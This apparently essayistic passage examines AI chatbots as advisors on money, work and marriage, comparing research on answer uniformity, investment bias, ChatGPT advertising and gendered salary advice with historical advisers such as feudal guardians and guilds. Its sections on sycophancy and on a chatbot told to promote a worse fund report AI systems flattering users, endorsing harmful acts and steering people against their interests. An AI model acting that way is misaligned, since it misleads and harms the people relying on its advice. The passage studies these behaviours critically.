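In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They converted the answers into numbers representing their meaning and compared them, which gave scores near 1 for answers that mean almost the same thing and near 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

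The paper's main example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores exaggerate how alike the answers are. Two answers to one question share a topic and a format, so they can score highly even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But Jiang and colleagues didn't put the questions to people, many of whom would also compare time to a river.

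When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Rarer answers included a candle and a glacier. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the models can produce unusual ideas that a user who asks once will probably not see. A nurse with a job offer may therefore learn more by asking for several quite different ways to handle it than by asking for the best way.

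Metaphors are only loose evidence about life advice. Similar advice can also be good advice. If every model tells a couple to pay off their credit card before investing, that is probably because most couples should. Similarity is more worrying when the right answer depends on the person.

### Advice on money and work

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings and attitude to risk. They asked four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, to divide each client's money among 20 investment products, and built statistical models to work out which facts had influenced the advice. In most cases, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight, and income made little difference. GPT-5.4 took more of the facts into account.

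Ross and Lo compared two clients by adding up the smaller of their two holdings in each product, then dividing by the sum of the larger holdings. If one client has 60% in a share fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. GPT-5.4's average was 0.36, so two clients typically had a little over half their money in the same products.

When the models had to search the web first, similarity rose in three of the four, and GPT-5.4's average reached 0.43, which corresponds to about 60% of the money. Web search also spread each client's money more widely, so individual clients could face less risk even as the clients as a group became more alike.

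Models from different companies can also favour the same investments. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that Microsoft was among the top three shares for every model tested. Simulated investors who followed one model's advice on shares put 31.57% of their money into Apple. A fund tracking the largest American companies held well under a tenth in Apple at the time.

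Some of this agreement may come from human experts. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models professional analysts' reports on investments and compared the models' ratings with the analysts'. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the analysts roughly 85% to 90% of the time when the analysts' ratings were removed from the reports, and more often when they were left in. Agreement without the ratings could simply reflect careful reading, since the rest of each report presumably supported the analyst's conclusion. The increase when the ratings were included is better evidence that the models follow experts.

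Human advisers don't necessarily treat their clients as individuals either. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2014), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and their 800,000 clients. Clients' age, income, risk tolerance and other recorded traits explained only 13% of the variation in how much they held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. Where an adviser's own investments were on record, they predicted the clients' investments better than anything else.

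Similar clients might have chosen similar advisers, so the researchers also followed clients who changed adviser and found that the adviser still mattered a great deal. The version published in 2017 reached the same conclusion with 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).

In Ross and Lo's test, the client's profile accounted for 88% of the variation in how much GPT-4o put into shares. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one for Canadian advisers, because an invented client has no circumstances beyond the profile and cannot ignore the advice. Still, GPT-4o seems to have tailored its advice to its clients more than the Canadian advisers did, though mainly to what the clients said about risk.

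The Canadian advisers did differ from one another. Moving from a fairly cautious adviser (25th percentile) to a fairly bold one (75th percentile) raised the portion of a client's portfolio held in shares by 20 percentage points. This made portfolios across the country more varied but did little for clients whose savings depended on their adviser's personal taste. Such variety is valuable mainly because thousands of advisers are unlikely to all make the same mistake. A country that relied on a few AI models would have less of this protection, even if the advice suited each client better.

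Careers advice from AI could also make lives more alike. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models rank AI above other reasonable choices when people ask what to study, where to work or what to invest in. If many students follow the same advice, they will enter the same job market at the same time.

### When the advisor agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions. They used about 3,000 requests for general advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or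 dishonest acts.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford (2026), this covers both the general advice and the Reddit posts. It must refer to percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. For general advice, humans affirmed users 39% of the time and the models were 48 points higher, at about 87%. The general advice gives a fairer comparison, because the human rate of zero on the Reddit posts results from how the posts were chosen.

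Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In each one, some participants got a response that endorsed their side of a conflict and others got one that disapproved. The last two columns show how much higher or lower the endorsed group scored than the other group on seven-point scales.

| People | Conflict | What else varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
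|---|---|---|---|---|
| **804** | Imagined | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **801** | Imagined | Reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **800** | Their own, in an eight-round chat | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing a conflict included apologising, trying to improve things and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those the AI had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed. Even so, people rated the endorsing replies as better and trusted them more. In the first and third experiments, they were about 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic AI again.

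Neither a warmer style nor labelling the reply as human or AI significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People put more trust in replies labelled as human, but flattery affected them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. A flattering friend would presumably do similar harm, but friends seem to flatter less often.

The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them humble. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged. The researchers also measured what people intended just after the conversation, and someone who felt justified then may still contact the other person later.

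If both sides of a quarrel had consulted the AI, its agreement with each would have pushed their opinions further apart. But they might have behaved more alike, since both would have been less willing to apologise. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and considering that view often leads someone to apologise first.

### What personalisation changes

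Personalisation could make advice less uniform, but the effect depends on whether the advisor learns about a person's circumstances or their opinions. A chatbot that knows about the nurse's debts and her sick parent can give her different advice than it gives a colleague with neither. If it knows she has complained about her manager for a year, it can also agree with her more convincingly.

The distinction isn't always clear. Risk tolerance is partly a fact about a client and partly an opinion, since people tend to feel bolder after share prices rise. If a client says she is adventurous and the model gives her mostly shares, the advice is personal but may do little more than repeat her description of herself. A good adviser would also ask when she needs the money and what she did the last time prices fell. Ross and Lo's results suggest that one answer can outweigh most of a client's other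 circumstances.

Google DeepMind's five-day trial found no sign that personalisation made people less critical of a chatbot's suggestions, but it did not test whether the advice became more varied or more flattering. A better test would give a chatbot facts about its users, their opinions, or both, and then count how often it told them something they didn't want to hear. Anthropic found that Claude flatters most on spirituality and relationships, so the test could start with those subjects.

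### Leaving local norms behind

A woman in a village where nobody divorces can ask a chatbot about divorce without her aunt finding out. This is an advantage over asking the elders, because the question alone could start gossip. But if she leaves her husband, the village will know, and her parents can still refuse to take her in.

In *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, says "There are trade-offs" and denies that looser family ties are better. Tight families, for example, provide a financial safety net. A woman who follows a chatbot's advice and loses that support will need money and somewhere to live, which the chatbot can't provide.

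The advice may also contain its own norms. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found gender bias in the job recommendations of every model it evaluated, though some models relied on national stereotypes less than others. *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations* (Dai, Ma and Wu, 2026) links models' stereotypes about women and empathy to the subjects and careers they recommend. A girl whose family thinks she should become a nurse because she is caring could get similar advice from an AI.

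Chatbots that agree with their users probably loosen conformity unevenly. A sycophantic chatbot will encourage a woman who already doubts her village's view of divorce, but it will also reassure a neighbour who accepts that view. It would therefore mainly free people who were already inclined to break with local norms.

If advisors did weaken local norms everywhere, individuals could have more choice while places became more alike, because villages that once disagreed about marriage would be consulting the same few models. But this would probably take a long time. Schulz and colleagues found that how much adult children of immigrants in Europe valued conformity still depended on how intensive kinship had been where their parents came from, even though they had grown up among people who did not share their attitudes.

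## Who gains and who loses when someone else chooses

A woman who asks a chatbot about divorce avoids her aunts' gossip, but the company that runs the chatbot has interests of its own, just as her aunts did. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act or advise on their behalf, but the agent has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. An adviser is dangerous mainly when both conditions hold, because a greedy adviser can do little harm to a client who can check every claim, and an expert who wants exactly what the client wants has little reason to mislead them. The client may not be able to tell from a bad result that the advice was dishonest, because honest advice sometimes turns out badly too.

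Suppose a financial adviser can recommend a fund that costs the client an extra $300 and pays the adviser a $100 commission. He may care about the client's losses, either out of kindness or because he fears for his reputation. He will recommend the fund if a dollar lost by the client matters to him less than a third as much as a dollar he earns. His advice can therefore improve if the commission is smaller or if he gives the client's losses more weight. He gives them more weight when the client understands fees, because that client is likely to notice the extra charge.

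### Lords who sold marriages

Feudal lords in England stood to gain a great deal from their wards and had little reason to care what the wards lost. When a tenant who held land by knight service died and left an underage heir, the right of wardship let the lord take over the land and keep its profits, apart from the cost of the heir's upkeep. The lord also chose whom the heir married. He could sell both rights, and some buyers wanted to marry a rich heir to their own son or daughter.

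The king was the greatest lord and had the most marriages to sell. In 1214 Geoffrey de Mandeville agreed to pay King John 20,000 marks, or about £13,300, to marry Isabella, Countess of Gloucester. She was a grown woman and John's former wife, but he still controlled her marriage. Geoffrey could not keep up the payments, and the next year he joined the barons who forced John to accept Magna Carta.

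Magna Carta limited guardians' powers in 1215. They could draw only reasonable revenues from a ward's land and had to keep up its buildings. They could not marry an heir to someone of lower rank, and had to tell the heir's close relatives before the wedding. Later versions of the charter dropped the duty to tell relatives. Nobody could force a widow to remarry, although she needed her lord's consent if she wished to.

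These rules protected a family's rank and property more than the heir's wishes. A lord could still marry a girl to a cruel man of her own class, or sell the right to do so. A male ward who refused an equal match owed his guardian the value of the marriage, so the guardian made money whether or not the ward agreed.

Henry VIII set up a Court of Wards in 1540 to manage the crown's wardships. Mothers often had to buy the wardship of their own children, sometimes against other bidders. The historian Joel Hurstfield concluded that officials and private buyers gained more from the system under Elizabeth I than the crown did.

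Parliament stopped wardship in 1646, during the civil war, and abolished it for good in 1660. To replace the king's lost income, it gave him duties on beer, cider and other drinks, so drinkers who had never owned land helped pay to free landowners' heirs. The 1660 Act also let a father name his children's guardian in his will. This moved the power from the lord to the family but gave the child no more say.

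### Daughters' marriages as insurance

Parents usually cared far more about a daughter than a lord did about a ward, but they could also gain more from her marriage than a salesman does from a commission. For a poor farming family, one gain was insurance.

In 1989 the economists Mark Rosenzweig and Oded Stark used records from villages in southern India to explain why families there married their daughters into distant households. A failed monsoon hits every farm in a village at once, so neighbours can do little to help one another, but in-laws further away may have had rain and be able to help.

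Distance helps because it makes the families' incomes less correlated. Suppose two families have equally variable incomes and share them completely. If the correlation between their incomes is ρ, the standard deviation of each family's income falls to √((1 + ρ)/2) times its original value. It falls by less than 3% if the in-laws live in the next village and the correlation is 0.9, but by more than a fifth if they live far away and the correlation is 0.2.

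Rosenzweig and Stark found that families with more variable farm profits tended to marry their daughters further away. These marriages were associated with steadier household food consumption from year to year. The daughter may have shared in that benefit, since her new household could ask her old one for help in a bad year. But she also had to live far from nearly everyone she knew, and the researchers didn't measure how she herself fared.

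The timing of marriages can also follow the family's needs. In 2020 Lucia Corno, Nicole Hildebrandt and Alessandra Voena compared rainfall with the marriages of about 400,000 women in sub-Saharan Africa and India. Droughts, which cut annual crop yields by 10% to 15%, raised a girl's yearly chance of child marriage by about 3% in Africa and lowered it by about 4% in India. If 100 of every 1,000 unmarried girls would marry in an ordinary year, about 103 would marry in a drought year in Africa and about 96 in India.

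The researchers attribute the difference to which family pays. In much of Africa the groom's family gives bridewealth, so a hungry household gets cattle or cash when a daughter marries. In India the bride's family usually has to pay a dowry, which is harder after a bad harvest. The girls' own interests don't easily explain the opposite effects, since girls had similar reasons to marry late in both places. Indian girls married a little later only because their parents were short of money.

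These effects are small, so drought explains little of child marriage. Parents who married off a daughter in a famine may also have believed that she would eat better in her husband's house. Still, the two studies show that drought can change when parents marry off a daughter they love.

### Who gained from the guilds

Masters plainly gained from guild rules. Historians disagree about whether apprentices and customers gained too.

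S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that guilds made good training possible. A new apprentice spoils materials and takes up his master's time, and the master recovers the cost later, when the boy is skilled but still works for his keep. If a rival can hire the boy away once he is skilled, the master loses his investment and has less reason to teach the next one. Guilds discouraged this by requiring apprentices to finish their terms before becoming masters, and by punishing masters who took on runaways. They could also act against a master who taught nothing. In Epstein's account, customers paid more but got better goods, and skills spread as journeymen travelled.

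Sheilagh Ogilvie has long argued the opposite, most fully in *The European Guilds* (2019). In her account, guilds mainly kept out competitors so that masters could charge customers more and pay workers less. Rulers allowed this because guilds paid for their privileges and helped collect taxes. She points out that people learned many of the same crafts without a guild, and that apprenticeships often lasted longer than the craft took to learn. Women learned their fathers' and husbands' trades at home. Guild officers tried to stop these women from working, which suggests that customers wanted to buy what they made.

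The numbers on women mostly support Ogilvie. Ilana Ben-Amos found that girls were only about 3% of the apprentices registered in Bristol in the mid-sixteenth century. Only a few cities, including Paris, Rouen and Cologne, had women's guilds. The Paris tailors' guild long restricted what seamstresses could make, until the crown gave them their own guild in 1675. The seamstresses' guild grew to around 3,000 members in the eighteenth century, which suggests that the old rules had held back many capable women.

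The numbers on outsiders are better for Epstein's side. In 2020 Maarten Prak, Clare Crowston and colleagues examined guild records from many European towns between 1600 and 1800. Most masters and apprentices in their sample were immigrants or locals with no family tie to a master, especially in large towns, so these guilds were not reserved for masters' sons. But a guild that admitted Christian men from many other towns could still exclude Jews, and records of the people admitted cannot show how many others never tried to join because they had no chance.

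Epstein may be right that masters needed some protection for their investment in training, but masters in London and Bristol kept taking apprentices even though about half left early. His argument also doesn't explain why a trade would need to exclude Jews or people born outside marriage. Excluding them protected members' income and status but did nothing to improve training. An apprentice who resented the rules had good reason to defend them once he had his own shop.

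### Advisers who sell investments

Financial advisers can earn more from one recommendation than another, and researchers can measure what clients lose. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to advisers. Some portfolios had a fault that benefited the adviser, such as chasing recent gains, which leads to more trading. Others gave the adviser little to earn, such as one in very low-fee index funds, which track a market.

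The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when a client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. Advisers who were merely incompetent would not so reliably make mistakes that benefited themselves. Schoar said in a statement to Congress that competition may not solve the problem, because if many customers know little about finance, advisers who make exaggerated claims can lure them away from honest ones.

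ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) puts the cost of such conflicts to Americans at $17 billion a year, with consumers' returns about one percentage point lower on average. That sounds small, but it compounds. If $10,000 grows at 5% a year for 30 years, it becomes about $43,200. At 4% it becomes about $32,400. The saver loses a quarter of the final sum and a third of the growth, and never gets a bill for it.

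Commissions are only part of the explanation. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared Canadian advisers' own investments with their clients'. The advisers typically followed their own advice. They traded often, chased returns, bought expensive funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were −3% a year, about the same as their clients'. They invested the same way after leaving the industry, so they were not doing it to win clients' trust.

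An adviser investing his own money feels every dollar he loses, so his w is 1. If he still buys the expensive fund, he must be wrong about what it costs him. Making him more honest would not help his clients, and banning his commission might not change his advice. Both studies' findings can be true, because firms that earn money from active funds have reason to hire and train people who believe in those funds. A chatbot that learned from the same kind of advice could have the same fault, even with no advertiser behind it.

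### How ChatGPT earns money from people who are deciding

ChatGPT has carried ads since 9 February 2026, first in the United States and later in many other countries. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free tier and the cheap Go subscription see ads, but people on the more expensive plans do not. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI matches ads to the subject of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. It labels the ads and keeps them separate from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but do not see anyone's chats. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

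OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, though the $3 billion rate may have been a seasonal peak. OpenAI has projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so ads remain a small part of its income.

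OpenAI sells advertisers the chance to reach people as they make decisions. In its August announcement, it described ChatGPT to them as the place "where decisions take shape" and gave looking for a job as one example. But its rules keep ads away from some of the most personal decisions. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, treat marriage, work and money quite differently from one another.

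| Subject | Ads the rules permit | Ads the rules exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Relationships** | None specific to finding a partner | Dating apps, and any ad beside a conversation about relationship distress |
| **Work** | Websites that list jobs | Individual job vacancies |
| **Money** | In the US, approved sellers of investing services, loans, credit cards, mortgages and financial planning | Debt settlement and credit repair, and any ad beside a conversation about serious financial hardship |

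The rules also exclude conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. But OpenAI can change its rules, and it has already changed the one on financial advertising. When the ads began in February, TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that OpenAI excluded advertisers in financial services. By November, a couple asking what to do with their savings could see an ad for a broker next to the answer.

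An answer that favours whoever pays is a much bigger problem than an ad beside an honest answer. OpenAI has promised not to give such answers, but users cannot easily check whether it keeps that promise. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that chatbots owe their users no fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty), so a chatbot could put an advertiser first without the user knowing.

Language models will favor a sponsor's products if someone tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, and found that sponsorship swayed what the models recommended. A short added request from the user removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Adding the request is easy, but it only helps people who suspect they need it. The experiments show what models can do under a seller's instructions,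 but they are not evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions.

Commissions on sales have been less successful so far. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. It removed the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. *Why OpenAI pivots ChatGPT away from e-commerce* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the removal to low use and a lack of flexibility for merchants.

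Shops still appear in ChatGPT's answers. *ChatGPT is giving out Black Friday coupon codes* (Yesilyurt, 2026) tracked a set of Black Friday questions and looked at the answers that showed products. The share of these with cards giving a retailer, a price and sometimes a coupon code rose from about 3% to 16% in four weeks. The cards did not become more common in answers to ordinary shopping questions. Forrester reports that Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February. Amazon now also buys ads in ChatGPT while blocking the programs that OpenAI uses to read websites, according to *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* (Scanlon, 2026).

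Every chatbot company also gains when people come back, whether they view ads or renew a subscription. OpenAI states as a principle that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", as quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. A company could keep that promise and still end up with a more flattering chatbot by keeping the versions its users prefer, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to a sycophantic AI.

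### A chatbot told to promote the worse fund

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) of the University of Bayreuth tested what happens when a financial chatbot favours one option. Participants invested a fixed sum in each of six periods and chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

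Which fund was better depended only on the size of the payments. Someone paying in 100 units a period kept the equivalent of 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second. Someone paying in 45 kept 39.1 and 37.8, so the first fund was better. The market multiplied both figures equally, so the better choice was the same however the index moved, and research on advice seldom has such a clear right answer.

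Investors saw the fees after they had fixed their payments. Some then chose alone, some talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and some talked to another participant. The researchers randomly told each chatbot which fund to promote, without suggesting any arguments. In one version, they told investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank, which would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Human advisers earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor picked their assigned fund. In both cases, investors knew that a bonus was at stake but not which fund paid it.

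| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot, neutral** | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| **Chatbot, from the bank** | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| **Another participant** | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot moved people strongly in both directions, more so than the human advisers did. A smaller group who said they worked as financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling people about the bank's interest made no detectable difference.

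The two figures for the neutral chatbot average 60.8%, slightly below the result for people who chose alone. So an advisor whose recommendation was unrelated to the client's interest didn't help overall, even though it explained the fees fluently. The chatbot would have to promote the right fund about 55% of the time for people to do as well as they did alone. When the researchers simply asked the same model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so the danger came from the instruction it was given rather than a lack of knowledge.

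Investors had little reason to check the sums, because under the payout rules choosing the wrong fund cost them less than 10 pence on average. Someone investing their real savings might be more careful. But real differences in fees also look small, and the stakes were just as low with human advisers, who persuaded fewer people than the AI did.

A 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues, cited by Greubel and colleagues, similarly found that telling people a chatbot's recommendation was sponsored did not significantly reduce its effect. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), disclosing an ad did lower people's trust in the AI. People may therefore trust an advisor less and still take its advice. They might also respond better to a warning that named the favoured product than to a general one about a bonus.

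### Different advice for women and men

An advisor with nothing to sell can still serve some people worse than others. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked AI models 86,000 times for help negotiating a job offer. The candidates differed only in sex.

In the first experiment, with 6,000 open-ended questions, the candidates stated their sex, and men were advised to ask for an average of $2,408 more than women. In the second, only first names and pronouns indicated their sex. All four models still recommended higher salaries for men, and the gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the gap varied so much, an average across the models is a poor guide to what any one user would be told.

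The models also advised women and men to negotiate for different things. In the first experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. When asked to rank 25 possible terms, the models placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. The differences closely matched what 500 American adults associated with the roles of caregiver and breadwinner.

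A woman with young children might welcome a suggestion to ask for remote work, but the models had no information about the candidates' families and inferred the need from a name. She would probably never notice, because each piece of advice looks sensible by itself and she would see the difference only if she asked again as a man. If she asked for $2,408 less in salary and her employer would have paid the higher amount, she would be about $115,000 behind after 30 years, assuming raises of 3% a year on both salaries. Born and colleagues did not follow real users, so we don't know how many act on such advice or what employers then pay.

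Traits other than sex also matter. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* found that models' job recommendations can follow national stereotypes. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, people who knew less about finance got advice that left them with less wealth, although they needed help the most.

The largest gap in salary advice may depend on whether the user is the employee or the employer. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) compared what ChatGPT's models recommended to each. With GPT-4o, the median figure was $23,000 higher for employees than for employers. A nurse and the clinic that wants to hire her could both be asking the same model. A human adviser who worked for both would have a conflict of interest, but the model's answers seem to have favoured whoever was asking, which is at least what a client would want.

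### People who had no other advisor

These conflicts look different to someone who would otherwise have no advice. An adviser who charges 1% a year earns $100 a year from a client with $10,000, which pays for few hours of work. Such a client usually chooses between asking a chatbot and deciding alone. In the Bayreuth experiment, more than a third of the people who decided alone picked the worse fund, and a chatbot that promoted the better one cut that share to about an eighth.

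Many people with tight budgets already use chatbots to help manage their money. JD Power, a data company, surveyed 4,000 Americans and found that 40% had used AI for this in the previous three months, according to NPR, the US public radio network. The largest group of users were "overextended", meaning roughly that they spent a little more than they earned and had some debt. More than a third of users said the advice had helped them make smarter decisions, about the same share as for advice from banks. This measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an adviser who has a conflict of interest, so it doesn't show that the advice served them well.

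David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, sees a human adviser once a year and asks ChatGPT in between. He asked it whether to put a raise towards his debts or his pension, and followed its advice to choose the pension. His parents had struggled with money, and he finds being able to ask at any time calming. He tells the chatbot off when it starts calling all his ideas great. A user who had never had another adviser might not know to do that.

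Other people cannot safely seek independent advice. A ward who doubted a match might have no one to ask but the guardian who stood to profit from it, and an apprentice's only expert was often his own master. Today a wife whose husband controls their money may have only his relatives and his accountant to ask. A chatbot gains nothing from keeping her in the marriage. If she can use it without her husband finding out, she may get advice from a source independent of him for the first time.

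Ads help pay for this access by supporting a free version of ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users across its free and paid plans. Poorer users therefore get an advisor with a financial interest in what they buy, while richer users can pay to avoid it. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that a company offering both kinds of plan also decides how capable to make the free one, so the gap could widen. OpenAI's rule against showing ads beside conversations about "serious financial hardship" helps people in crisis, but it may not protect people who are merely overextended, and they are likely customers for credit cards.

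### Who pays for bad advice

Parents who chose a bad husband for their daughter might have to take her back and return the bridewealth, and they could lose the son-in-law's help in old age. A go-between who misjudged a family would face complaints at the next wedding. If a patron got a friend to give a post to a useless client, the friend would be slower to do him another favor. By contrast, a lord who had sold a ward's marriage lost nothing if the marriage was miserable.

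Elders who shared the consequences of a decision had a reason to be careful, but only about the consequences they shared. The African families who married off daughters in a drought received the bridewealth and also lived with the consequences. A father could care a great deal about whether his son-in-law was solvent and much less about whether his daughter liked the man.

A chatbot company loses almost nothing when one user makes a bad decision on its advice. A scandal could damage the company's reputation and hurt it far more than losing a good name would hurt one family, but small losses spread over many people rarely cause a scandal. If a fault in the chatbot's advice costs a million users $50 each, they lose $50 million in total. A single client who lost that much through a human adviser would sue, but none of these users loses enough to hire a lawyer or even to notice.

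Companies can also fail to learn of large losses that their chatbots' advice causes users. If the nurse moves to another city on a chatbot's advice and is unhappy there, she may blame the clinic or herself and keep paying for her subscription. If her mother had talked her into the move, her mother would have heard every week how unhappy she was.

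## Rules and designs that protect people who rely on an advisor

A company that loses almost nothing when its chatbot gives bad advice has little reason to be careful. Human advisors were often in the same position, and judges and legislators responded with rules on free consent, undue influence, loyalty and the right to leave. Each rule addressed a particular kind of abuse, so some suit AI advisors better than others. Developers can also protect users by changing how chatbots answer.

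### Free consent

Under the medieval church's rules, a couple could marry by consenting, but a bride might consent because she was afraid of her mother. Modern law on forced marriage therefore looks at how the family obtained consent.

In England and Wales it is a crime to use violence, threats or any other coercion to make someone marry, if the person doing so believes, or ought to realise, that the other may not be consenting freely. The maximum sentence is seven years. Under the official notes to the *Anti-Social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014*, the offence applies even if the wedding does not go ahead. Force can include psychological, financial and emotional pressure, according to the UK government's *Multi-agency statutory guidance for dealing with forced marriage and multi-agency practice guidelines*. Since February 2023 it has also been an offence to do anything to make a child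 marry before turning 18, so a 17-year-old's consent is no defence.

Family courts can issue a forced marriage protection order, which sets out what particular relatives must or must not do. A local authority can apply on the victim's behalf, and in an emergency a judge can make the order before the relatives know about it. Anyone who breaks it faces up to five years in prison. Because the order is a civil measure, a daughter can seek protection without asking the police to prosecute her parents.

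Officials check in private whether a person consents to a marriage. Her answer is good evidence of consent only if she could have said no without her family finding out. The Scottish Government's *Forced Marriage Practitioner Guidance* (2014) tells staff to see her alone, even if others have come with her, in a secure place where nobody can overhear. Staff may get only one conversation with her. The UK government adds that relatives, friends, neighbours and community leaders should not act as interpreters, even if they offer reassurances.

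All this depends on someone outside the family speaking to her alone. The government's Forced Marriage Unit learns of several hundred possible or actual cases a year, and officials think many more go unreported. Victims may say nothing because they fear "isolation or worse", as the UK government's *Forced Marriage Consultation* puts it. The law does not automatically undo the marriage, so a victim may still need an annulment or a divorce.

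The rules for the private interview are more relevant to chatbots than a ban on coercion, which would prevent very little bad AI advice because a chatbot cannot disown its user or lock her in a bedroom. A chatbot cannot tell whether a woman's brother is reading over her shoulder or will open her chat history tonight. Advice that would be sensible in most families could also endanger her. The UK government warns that involving the family, or trying any form of mediation or family counselling, can put a victim of forced marriage at risk. If a chatbot suggests an honest talk with her parents, they might take her abroad sooner. It should first ask whether she can talk safely, then tell her how to reach the Forced Marriage Unit.

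Developers could adapt the private interview for AI agents. If an agent has talked a nurse into resigning, her approval of her resignation letter means more when she gives it the next morning, outside the conversation in which the agent persuaded her.

### Undue influence

People also give away a great deal to advisors who never threaten them. English judges dealt with this through the doctrine of undue influence, which allows a court to undo a transaction if someone made it under the sway of a person they trusted or obeyed. The best-known case concerns a religious order, and Allen (2022) describes it in detail in *Allcard v Skinner*.

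In 1868 a London clergyman introduced a 26-year-old woman named Allcard to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the poor. Her wealthy father died the same year and left her property. She joined formally in 1870 and later took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. She gave the mother superior, Skinner, large sums of money and railway stock, mostly between 1871 and 1874. Under the sisterhood's rules, she could not seek outside advice without Skinner's consent. When she spoke of leaving, Skinner told her she was bound for life. She left in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and sued in 1885 to recover gifts worth £10,171, about £1.3 million in 2020 money.

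The trial judge ruled against Allcard, reasoning that she had known the rules when she chose to join and that her brother, a barrister, had advised her. On appeal, the judges considered only two gifts of railway stock from 1874, and looked at her situation when she made them instead of when she joined. They presumed undue influence because of the religious relationship, so Skinner had to prove that Allcard had given freely. Skinner could not, largely because Allcard had received no adequate independent advice. Yet the judges found that nobody had pressed Allcard to join and that Skinner had not enriched herself. The presumption exists to prevent abuse, so it can apply to a recipient who has done nothing wrong.

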